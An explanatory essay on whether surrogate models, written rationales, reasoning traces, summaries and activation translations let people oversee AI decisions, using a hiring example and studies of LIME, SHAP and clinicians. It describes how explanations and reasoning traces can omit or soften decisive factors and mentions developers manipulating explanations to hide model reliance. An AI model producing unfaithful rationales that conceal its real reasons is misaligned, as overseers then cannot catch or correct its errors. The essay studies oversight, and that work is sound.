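# Whether summaries and other indirect explanations let people oversee AI decisions

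## What it takes to oversee a decision one cannot inspect directly

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system by people who can stop, change or reverse its decisions. Lawmakers increasingly require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, obliges the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer has to notice that a decision is wrong before doing anything about it, and that is often hard. Many current systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through millions or billions of numerical operations, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the system ranked a job applicant tenth. Overseers therefore rely on indirect explanations, such as a simplified model of the system, a text that gives reasons, or a summary. How many wrong decisions a person can catch this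 way is disputed.

### One applicant and five kinds of evidence

*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company whose AI system ranks job applicants from their résumés and test results. A hiring manager then decides whom to interview. The system ranks an applicant called April tenth. Suppose also that the system is a large language model, that the company interviews eight people, and that April would have ranked third if not for a fourteen-month gap in her employment, which has no bearing on the job. Her ranking is therefore wrong, and the manager is the person responsible for overseeing the system.

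The company might show the manager a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one. To build it, an analyst repeatedly changes details of April's application, records how her rank moves, and fits a short formula with a weight for each detail. The analyst uses only the system's inputs and outputs. The gap appears in the formula only if the analyst thought to vary it and its effect is simple enough for the formula to capture. If the system marks down gaps in older applicants but ignores them in younger ones, a formula with one weight per detail cannot show that the effect depends on age.

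A written rationale is a paragraph of reasons that a language model writes after the rank is set. The model uses the application, the rank, and whatever it has learned about how people justify such rankings. It might write that April has led fewer projects than her competitors. That could be true and still have played no part in her rank, because nothing in how the model writes the rationale ties it to the computation that set the rank.

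Many language models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. The manager has more reason to read the trace than the rationale, since the model produces its answer with the trace as part of its input. But much of the network's computation is never written out, so the gap can lower April's rank even if the trace discusses only her qualifications. Traces can also be long, so some companies show users a reasoning summary, usually written by a second model. That model works only from the trace, so it cannot restore what the trace leaves out, and it may drop a half-sentence about the gap or soften it to "less recent experience".

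Activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes between input and output, are closer to the source than the trace is. Researchers can train another model to translate them into words, and the translation might reveal the gap even if the trace omits it. Information is lost when researchers choose which activations to translate, since there are far too many to read them all. The translating model can also distort the information by writing a precise sentence where the numbers support only a vague one.

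### What an overseer needs

All five leave something out. Whether the omission matters depends on what the manager has to know and what else the job takes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derives four requirements from it. The overseer needs causal power, which means that something they do must be able to change the system or its effects. They lack it if, for example, the stop button is broken. They need epistemic access, defined as "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They need self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through, which exhaustion or boredom can take away. And they need fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk and giving due weight to the interests of the people affected.

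On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and the intention to do the job, each to the degree that the setting demands. The first three together make a person morally responsible. A manager who lacks epistemic access because of a misleading rationale is therefore not morally responsible for the error that follows. This is uncomfortable for companies that put a person in the loop mainly to have someone to blame.

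The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, adopts the same requirements. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes several cases in which one of them was missing. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them to. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees passed the notices on without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume.

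Better explanations would have done little in any of these cases, because explanations can help mainly through epistemic access. In Sterz and colleagues' overview of what helps and hinders overseers, methods for explaining outputs, what-if analyses and log files serve only epistemic access, whereas training can serve all four requirements. Explanations could still help somewhat with the other three. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer who has to justify every override may let a wrong decision stand for lack of a good argument, and an explanation could supply that argument.

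That requirement is easier to meet than it may look, because it concerns the overseer's situation, not the system's internals. Overseers need to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what they can do about it and what effect that would have. Sterz and colleagues say this knowledge need not be perfect. A manager who knows that the gap moved April down seven places, that it should not have, and how to put her back on the list has enough access for this decision, even without seeing the model's activations. Indirect access is therefore acceptable in principle, but the EDPS raises a practical objection. It lists the belief that explainable AI improves oversight among its flawed assumptions, because explanation tools tend to clarify routine decisions and can leave the system's limits hidden in unusual ones, where the overseer matters most.

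### Understanding as a set of abilities

"Sufficient knowledge" is hard to measure. Speith and colleagues instead treat understanding as a set of abilities, which are easier to test. They sort these abilities into six groups: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting what the system will do, intervening on the system, explaining it, and designing such a system.

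For the hiring manager, prediction means saying roughly where another applicant with a similar gap would rank. The manager should also be able to say what would have changed the decision, in this case that April would have come third without the gap. Many philosophers regard answers to such counterfactual questions as a mark of understanding. The manager also has to spot errors, which Speith and colleagues call assessing. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. One manager may have learned from experience that people with gaps rank low, and so predict the rankings well without seeing this as a fault. Another, who has worked with April, may see at once that tenth place is absurd but have no idea how it came about.

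Oversight requires the ability to assess. Knowledge of the field is sometimes enough for this, without any explanation. It is less likely to be enough when the fault lies in the reasons behind a ranking, as with discrimination. Speith and colleagues argue that the overseer may then need information about how the system reached its output. It is therefore important to name the ability in question. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), which builds on their account to write requirements for software, counts a person as understanding something if they have "one or several" of the abilities. That standard is too weak for an overseer, because a manager who can read the ranking but do nothing else with it would already count as understanding it.

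Speith and colleagues consider the objection that abilities are only a result of understanding, so a person might understand a system and be unable to show it. They concede that abilities may not capture the whole concept, but this matters little for oversight, since understanding that never affects what a person can do will not help them catch an error. They also consider the reverse case, in which someone parrots an explanation or guesses correctly without understanding anything. Harder tests address much of this worry, such as asking for the explanation in other words or for predictions across a range of altered cases.

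The account does exclude taking people's word that they understand something. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts experiments, published by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil in 2002, in which participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, after which they rated their understanding lower than before. Psychologists call their initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil found it to be larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

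One would expect the same illusion when people try to understand how an AI system reaches a decision, since that is also a question about a mechanism. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that users' ratings of their own understanding consistently fell when researchers asked them to apply what they thought they understood. People can also underestimate how much an explanation has helped them. In another study from the survey, explanations of a transparent model improved people's scores on tests of understanding but had no significant effect on how well they felt they understood. So when a manager finds a rationale clear but has not yet had to apply it, that sense of clarity is poor evidence of whether the manager understands the decision.

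### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. Researchers had often conflated the two. The paragraph about April's projects is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They write that this may be the worst case if the explanation is merely plausible.

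They argue that people cannot tell by reading an explanation whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches the model. Anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Readers judge whether an explanation is plausible, so faithfulness has to be tested on the system itself. One test is to delete the part of the input that was decisive according to the explanation and see whether the decision changes. Anyone who can rerun the hiring system can try this on April's application, first without the list of projects and then without the gap.

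No explanation will pass every such test. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation is an approximation and by definition loses information, so for some inputs it must depart from what the model does. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task and kind of input. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether a model that is strictly false can still give understanding.

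An unfaithful explanation can even help users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's decision. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides, but users soon do better because they distrust decisions that seem to be based on punctuation. So an explanation that helps users is not necessarily faithful. The help is also limited, because a manager with such a tool would learn to doubt April's rank but not that the gap caused it, and so would not know what to fix in the system.

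### Counting the errors an overseer catches

Overseers can feel that they understand a decision, or read a faithful explanation of it, and still miss errors, so we have to count how many they catch. Suppose a manager reviews 100 of the system's decisions, 20 of them wrong, and accepts or rejects each. The table gives invented results for a manager who sees only the decisions, one who also gets a persuasive rationale for each, and one whose rationales make the decisions easier to check.

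| | No explanation | Persuasive rationale | Checkable rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the system (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Decisions accepted, of 100 | 72 | 90 | 76 |
| Wrong decisions rejected, of 20 | 12 | 6 | 16 |
| Right decisions rejected, of 80 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Correct judgments, of 100 | 76 | 82 | 88 |
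| Discrimination (d′) | 1.09 | 1.12 | 2.12 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong decisions the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right decisions the overseer rejects. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, so its rate is one minus the hit rate. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes overreliance from trust, which is a willingness to rely on a system and may or may not lead to overreliance.

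The persuasive rationale increases trust and raises acceptance from 72 decisions to 90. A company that measured only trust or acceptance would report a success, even though the number of wrong decisions people accept rises from 8 to 14, and overreliance from 40 to 70 per cent.

Even the number of correct judgments rises, from 76 to 82, because most of the decisions were right to begin with and a more lenient manager accepts more of them. A manager who accepted everything would judge 80 correctly but catch no errors. The persuasive rationale led to six more missed errors and twelve fewer needless rejections, so it did harm on balance if a missed error is more than twice as bad as a needless rejection. That seems likely in hiring, where a rejection may mean no more than a second look at an application.

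The hit rate alone is no more reliable, since a manager who rejected everything would score a perfect 1.0. Psychologists deal with this through signal detection theory, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Each decision seems wrong to the overseer to some degree, and the overseer rejects those that pass a threshold. Discrimination is the difference between how wrong incorrect decisions seem on average and how wrong correct ones seem. The usual measure is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The position of the threshold, called response bias, is a separate quantity.

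The persuasive rationale changed almost nothing about the manager's ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones, as measured by d′, which is 1.09 without it and 1.12 with it. But the manager's threshold for rejecting a decision rose from 0.29 to 1.08 standard deviations above the neutral point, so the manager now wants much stronger evidence before rejecting anything. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate would have shown a fall from 0.40 to 0.25 and wrongly suggested that the manager had become worse at telling the two apart. Instructions or incentives may bring a threshold back down, but an overseer who cannot tell good decisions from bad needs better information. However, d′ assumes two bell curves of equal width, and with only 20 wrong decisions, a single extra catch moves the hit rate by five percentage points.

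*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes this framework for overseers of AI, and adds that anyone who applies it to unfair decisions must first choose a standard of fairness. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the overseer's task further. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. April's manager can fail at any of these points. The rationale may omit the gap, the manager may miss it because it appears in the fortieth line, or the manager may see it and mistake it for a good reason.

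The pattern in the "persuasive" column has appeared in an experiment cited by *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of weighing what each one said. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* helps explain the "checkable" column. It concludes from earlier research that an explanation's benefit depends largely on whether it helps users verify the output. The manager could do that with a rationale that gave the dates of April's gap and the number of places she lost because of it, but not with a well-written paragraph on the strengths of the other nine applicants.

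## A simple model standing in for a complex one: LIME and the dispute over idealisation

One form of indirect access is the surrogate model, such as the formula with one weight per detail that April's manager might receive. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method for producing one, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME works on any black box, meaning a system that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. It is local because the formula has to imitate the system only for cases close to the one it explains. Critics object that a formula cannot explain a system if it computes something quite different. Defenders answer that physicists explain gases in much the same way, using idealised models.

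### From altered applications to a formula

Like the surrogate in the previous section, LIME starts from altered copies of April's application and the system's score for each. It gives each copy a weight between zero and one, which is higher the more closely the copy resembles the original. It then fits a linear formula to the scores, counting errors on heavily weighted copies more, and keeps only a handful of the application's details in the formula so that a person can read it.

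Ribeiro and colleagues write this as a minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the case to explain, f is the black box, and G is a family of readable formulas, such as linear ones. The explanation ξ(x) is the formula g with the lowest total of two penalties. L measures how far g departs from f near x, where πₓ defines what counts as near, and Ω(g) measures how complex g is. For linear formulas,

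L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies z. D is the distance between a copy and the original, and σ sets how slowly the weight falls with distance. The formula g works on z′, a simplified version of the copy. For a text, z′ is a list of the words present and absent. Ω is infinite for any formula with more than K details, so K is a hard limit on length.

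To see what the result is good for, suppose the hiring system scores applicants out of 100. It starts from 60, adds 2 points for each year of experience, and subtracts 3 for each month of an employment gap after the twelfth. April has ten years of experience and a fourteen-month gap, so she scores 60 + 20 − 6 = 74. The analyst sees only the scores, not the rule. The table shows April's application and seven altered copies. One month of gap or one year of experience counts as one unit of distance, and σ is set to 2.

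| Gap (months) | Experience (years) | System's score | Weight | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (April) | 10 | 74 | 1.00 | 74.0 |
| 13 | 10 | 77 | 0.78 | 76.9 |
| 15 | 10 | 71 | 0.78 | 71.1 |
| 14 | 9 | 72 | 0.78 | 72.0 |
| 14 | 11 | 76 | 0.78 | 76.0 |
| 12 | 10 | 80 | 0.37 | 79.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 0.02 | 85.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 0.0001 | 91.2 |

The best-fitting formula is 74 − 2.87 × (gap − 14) + 2 × (experience − 10). It is almost exactly right for April and her nearest neighbours. It is 5.5 points too high when the gap differs from hers by four months, and it gives an applicant with no gap 114 on a scale that ends at 100. A manager who multiplied fourteen months by 2.87 would conclude that the gap had lowered April's score by 40 points, when it had lowered it by 6. The formula can be used to estimate how one month more or less would change her score, but not how much the whole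 gap changed it.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a system's output curves sharply even close to the case, there may be no linear formula that is faithful to it. They suggest estimating how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing the estimate to the user. In the example, it would look excellent because the copies that expose the problem carry almost no weight. The copies are also a random sample, so two runs can produce different explanations of the same decision. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook.

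Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed the main alternative, SHAP. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the members. SHAP divides the difference between a case's score and the average score among the details of the case. A detail's share is the change in the score when that detail becomes known, averaged over every order in which the details could become known:

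φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all details, S is a set of details that leaves out detail i, and f(S) is the expected score when only the details in S are known. If a typical applicant has eight years of experience, no gap and a score of 76, then April's gap contributes −6 and her experience +4, which gives 74. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one additive explanation has all three of these properties: its shares add up exactly to the score, an absent detail gets no share, and a detail's share never falls when the system changes to rely on it more. Explanations made with LIME's usual weights lack at least one of these properties. Exact SHAP values take a lot of computation, so programs estimate them, often by assuming that the details vary independently.

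### What people noticed with LIME

The evidence that LIME helps people comes mostly from tests on faulty models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each picture that mattered most to the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

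The students judged only a bad classifier, so the experiment didn't test whether explanations would also make them distrust a good one, and some of the lost trust may have been general suspicion. Another experiment in the paper compared two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. One was right on 94.0 per cent of test posts from the collection it had learned from, but on only 57.3 per cent of new web pages, because it had picked up quirks of that collection. The other scored 88.6 and 69.0 per cent. Crowd workers who saw explanations of how each classifier had labelled a few documents usually picked the second, although the first had the higher test accuracy.

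In both experiments, people judged whether to rely on a classifier at all. That is part of oversight, and LIME did well at it. But April's manager has to decide about April, and a tool that reveals a flaw across many decisions may still explain one of them wrongly.

### The rationalisation objection

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) sets out the main objection to surrogates in three premises. A surrogate computes a different function from the original. It also imitates the original imperfectly, so the two sometimes give different outputs. An explanation with both faults probably provides no significant understanding of the original. Fleisher calls this the rationalisation objection, because critics compare such explanations to reasons people make up after acting. Babic and colleagues, whom he quotes, say they leave people with "ersatz understanding".

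The most influential critic is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that "explanations must be wrong." Her reason is that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. She adds that a surrogate that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent. Since people can't know for certain which explanations are wrong, they can't trust any of them, or the black box.

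This claim is too strong, because anyone with access to both models can run them on the case in hand and see whether they agree. But how much the disagreements matter depends on which decisions they affect. In the earlier example, the manager reviews 100 decisions, 20 of them wrong. If the models disagreed on ten decisions, spread evenly, two of those would be wrong. If unusual applicants caused both the system's errors and the surrogate's, all ten might be wrong, and the manager would lack a usable explanation for half of the wrong decisions, which most need one. With SHAP, comparing totals would not reveal the problem, because its shares add up to the score by design.

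A surrogate can also match the original's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that the tool depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. An overseer who trusted the surrogate might therefore order the removal of an input that the tool never had, although Rudin's argument does not show that COMPAS treats people fairly.

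Rudin's remedy is to use models that people can read directly. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results helped the team correct faults in the data and improve its predictions significantly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports Rudin's conclusion that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

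The case is strong for bail decisions and credit scores, and much weaker for systems that process images or free text. Fleisher points out that many developers find neural networks have a clear advantage there, and nobody can replace the language model that reads April's résumé with three rules about her age. Supposedly interpretable models can also make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes, according to work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cited in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022).

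### Gases, bats and useful falsehoods

Fleisher accepts the objection's first two premises but rejects the third, arguing that scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. Physicists derive it by treating the molecules as if they did not interact, although they do. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an idealisation. Biologists go further when they explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, but it still shows why sharing benefits bats that meet repeatedly.

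According to Fleisher, LIME's distortions bring the same benefits as idealisations in science. They make the model simple enough to grasp. They show which details don't matter, since a detail with a weight of zero is like the molecular forces that the gas law leaves out. They also direct attention to one pattern among many. LIME's pattern is the effect of small changes, which are the ones a rejected loan applicant could realistically make. Fleisher concludes that a surrogate can be false and still give real understanding, if it is as well supported as a good scientific model. He claims no more than this, and concedes that different methods often disagree and that successful uses may be rare at the moment.

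The comparison with gases also shows how much depends on that support. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that the false part of an idealisation adds only convenience. Physicists can do without it by writing the gas law as a series:

PV/(NkT) = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

N is the number of molecules and k is a constant. The term with B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with C for those among three, and so on. In a thin, hot gas the volume is so large that these terms almost vanish, which leaves the ideal gas law. So a physicist can establish that the interactions are irrelevant without pretending that they don't exist. If the terms did not vanish, the idealisation would wrongly flag the interactions as irrelevant, but it would be just as simple and vivid.

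By the same reasoning, a zero in LIME's formula is useful only if the detail made no difference to the decision. No one can check this by adding the missing terms one at a time, because a surrogate with all its simplifications removed would be the black box again, as the philosopher Andrés Páez points out in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*. But an overseer can enter any input into a hiring system, which a physicist can't do with a gas, and can therefore change the detail and see whether the decision changes.

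### A test for harmless distortions

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) later developed this idea into a way of evaluating explanation methods. The paper contrasts the gas law, which distorts something that makes no difference to the result, with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM used for nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This simplification changed the result by putting a disproportionate share of the blame on farmers, and the institute later removed it.

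Sullivan takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens the principle that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference, and proposes several ways to test for it. One is to require that the surrogate e give the same output as the black box b for every input, so that b(x) = e(x). She calls another test elimination. It takes the details that the explanation treats as irrelevant, removes any of them from the input, and requires that the decision stay the same:

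b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of supposedly irrelevant details

X is the full set of details. Jacovi and Goldberg's deletion test, from the previous section, removes the details an explanation presents as decisive, whereas elimination removes the rest and so can expose a cause the explanation leaves out. An explanation that tells April's manager only about her projects fails if deleting the gap moves April from tenth place to third.

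Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail. For the requirement of identical outputs, she cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method matched the black box about 85 per cent of the time and LIME often did worse. This is weak evidence against LIME, which is meant to match the black box only near one case. Elimination is a fairer test, but Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied it. She cites evidence that small changes to an input can alter the methods' explanations, and infers that they do not reliably pass. Her conclusion also assumes that the methods are meant to provide Strevens's kind of idealisation. Her warning is well argued, but it does not establish how often the methods fail.

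LIME can fail elimination even when it works as intended. Suppose the hiring system instead takes 6 points from anyone with a gap of more than twelve months, however long the gap is. Ben has ten years of experience and a gap of 24 months. Altered copies with gaps of 22 or 26 months score the same as his application, so LIME gives the gap a weight of almost zero. Yet Ben would score 6 points higher without the gap. An analyst who had deleted the gap from some copies, as LIME does with words in a text, would have found this difference. The explanation depends on how the analyst alters the copies, and a manager who sees only the list of weights cannot tell how that was done.

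Fleisher's defence of small changes does not apply to oversight. An applicant who wants to do better next time benefits from knowing which small changes would help, but an overseer wants to know whether an improper factor affected the decision. That factor may be one the applicant cannot change, such as age or sex. Sullivan adds that physicists know where the gas law stops working, while most people who read an explanation of an AI decision do not know where its simplifications lie.

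### When two methods give two answers

SHAP compares Ben with the typical applicant. His gap contributes −6 and his experience +4, so SHAP ranks the gap first, while LIME ranks experience first and the gap last. Both calculations are correct, but LIME estimates the effect of small changes to Ben's current details, while SHAP estimates what each detail contributed relative to an average. A manager who received both lists without being told this difference would just see a contradiction.

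Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. One recalled a loan refusal in which one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against. All but one thought it pointless to compare the methods' numbers, since the methods measure different things.

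To measure disagreement, Krishna and colleagues defined several scores. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

For Ben's two explanations with k = 1, it is zero. They applied their measures to six explanation methods, eight models and four real datasets, and found that the explanations often disagreed across types of model and data. They then ran an online study that showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A hiring manager is unlikely to do better than these specialists.

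*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that a developer can control how far its explanations agree. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods that agree can both miss the gap. Sullivan suggests using several methods together, as chemists do with two incompatible models of chemical bonds. This would require a rule for weighing conflicting answers, and she warns that multiple explanations can confuse and overload people, so the approach may suit engineers auditing a model best. Developers can also manipulate such explanations to hide what a model relies on.

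### What an overseer can do with a surrogate

Páez doubts that surrogates are idealisations. Several equally accurate surrogates of the same model can use different features, so we can't say that any one of them has isolated the factors that made the difference. In a companion chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez agrees with Rudin that surrogates are always false as explanations, and asks only that they be "true enough" for what people want to do with them. On this view, a surrogate is a tool, and it succeeds if people can use it to predict what the model will do, work out what would change its output, and act on that knowledge.

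He prefers surrogates that imitate the whole model to local ones like LIME, which he thinks give people scattered correlations and no idea of how the model works in general. His main example is a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a model of diabetes risk. In a user study, participants could use the tree to work out what would change a prediction and which groups of patients were at high risk, and they answered more questions about those groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. But the tree was less accurate than the model it imitated. An auditor could use it to find a suspicious rule, but a doctor could not use it alone to establish why the model had classified a particular patient as high-risk, because the tree and the model might differ on that patient.

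The rationalisation objection fails as a general argument, since Fleisher is right that people can learn something true from a false model. But he defends only a degree of understanding, and an overseer needs more. Scientists who use the gas law want a pattern that holds for many gases, and they can tolerate exceptions because they know roughly where to expect them. An overseer has to get one person's case right, and handling exceptions is a large part of the job. So a surrogate is adequate only if it passes something like Sullivan's elimination test on the case in question. Where a readable model is equally accurate, Rudin's advice to use it directly is better still, because the overseer can then follow the actual calculation. Páez himself describes Jung and colleagues' bail rule, which uses only a defendant's age and previous failures to appear. On a dataset of 165,000 cases, it matched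 complex models trained on 64 features, which leaves little reason to use the complex models and explain them with surrogates.

More recent theoretical work makes a general guarantee of faithfulness look unlikely. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) surveys proofs by Bassan and colleagues (2024) and Adolfi and colleagues (2025) that finding explanations which are both readable and faithful is typically NP-hard or worse, so no known method stays fast as models grow. These results concern the hardest cases and do not show that any particular explanation is wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that common methods, including SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves.

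Oh still defends using these methods in science to generate hypotheses that researchers then test by other means, a narrower purpose than the one for which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME. This defence does not cover generative models, which include today's language models. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that methods built for one specific task, such as changing an input and observing the result, can be much more reliable than general-purpose ones. April's manager could do this by having the system score her application again without the gap. The manager would first have to suspect the gap, and a list of weights from LIME or SHAP is a reasonable place to look for features to test, as the students found with the snow.

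## Doctors and grant screeners shown an AI's reasons

A doctor who receives an AI's diagnosis has to decide whether it is right about one patient, whereas the students who saw LIME highlight the snow had to decide whether to rely on a classifier in general. Researchers test whether reasons help with decisions about single cases by giving one group an AI's recommendation alone and another group the same recommendation with reasons. Comparing people who get both with people who have no AI would mix the effect of the reasons with the effect of the recommendation. For oversight, the groups' results matter most when the recommendation is wrong.

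### Wrong medical advice, with and without reasons

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran an online experiment with 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Specialists who had reviewed the patients' records supplied the correct answers. Some of the AI predictions came from a deliberately biased model, which, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction.

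Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. That difference of about two points could easily be chance. The heat maps could have exposed the bias, because they highlighted parts of the X-ray with no bearing on the diagnosis. But about two thirds of the clinicians did not know that such models could be systematically biased, so they may not have recognised a misplaced highlight as a warning. By contrast, the students who spotted the snow had all taken a course in machine learning.

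Reasons in words had a larger effect, for better and worse. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital, who made 3,855 decisions. Each decision was an answer to an exam question about which of five drugs to prescribe, though the paper calls the decisions diagnostic. The students first divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4o, with or without its reasons, and divided the points again. Accuracy was the average share of points on the drug the answer key marked correct.

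GPT-4o was right 73 per cent of the time. Its reasons raised the students' accuracy from 87.4 to 93.7 per cent when it was right, and lowered it from 14.3 to 9.4 per cent when it was wrong. The loss was largest among students whose first answer was right, the ones who most resembled good overseers. After wrong advice, they put 35.7 per cent of their points on the right drug if the advice came without reasons, but only 21.3 per cent if it came with them.

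Half of the students saw percentages, such as 70 per cent for one drug and 30 for another, instead of a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages made the reasons more harmful, because adding reasons to wrong advice lowered students' results by 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 without. With standard errors of 2.4 and 2.1 points, the difference could be due to chance. After wrong advice, students who saw percentages and reasons also put more on the right drug (11.6 per cent) than students who saw a single recommendation and reasons (7.3 per cent). Percentages therefore seem to have protected students somewhat from wrong advice, even if reasons undid part of that protection.

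SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues that points the same way, though more weakly than the first version of their paper suggested. People corrected 16.2 per cent of the AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5 per cent when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. In August 2026 the researchers revised the paper, reported that the differences among their four conditions narrowly missed statistical significance, and dropped "persuasion" from the title.

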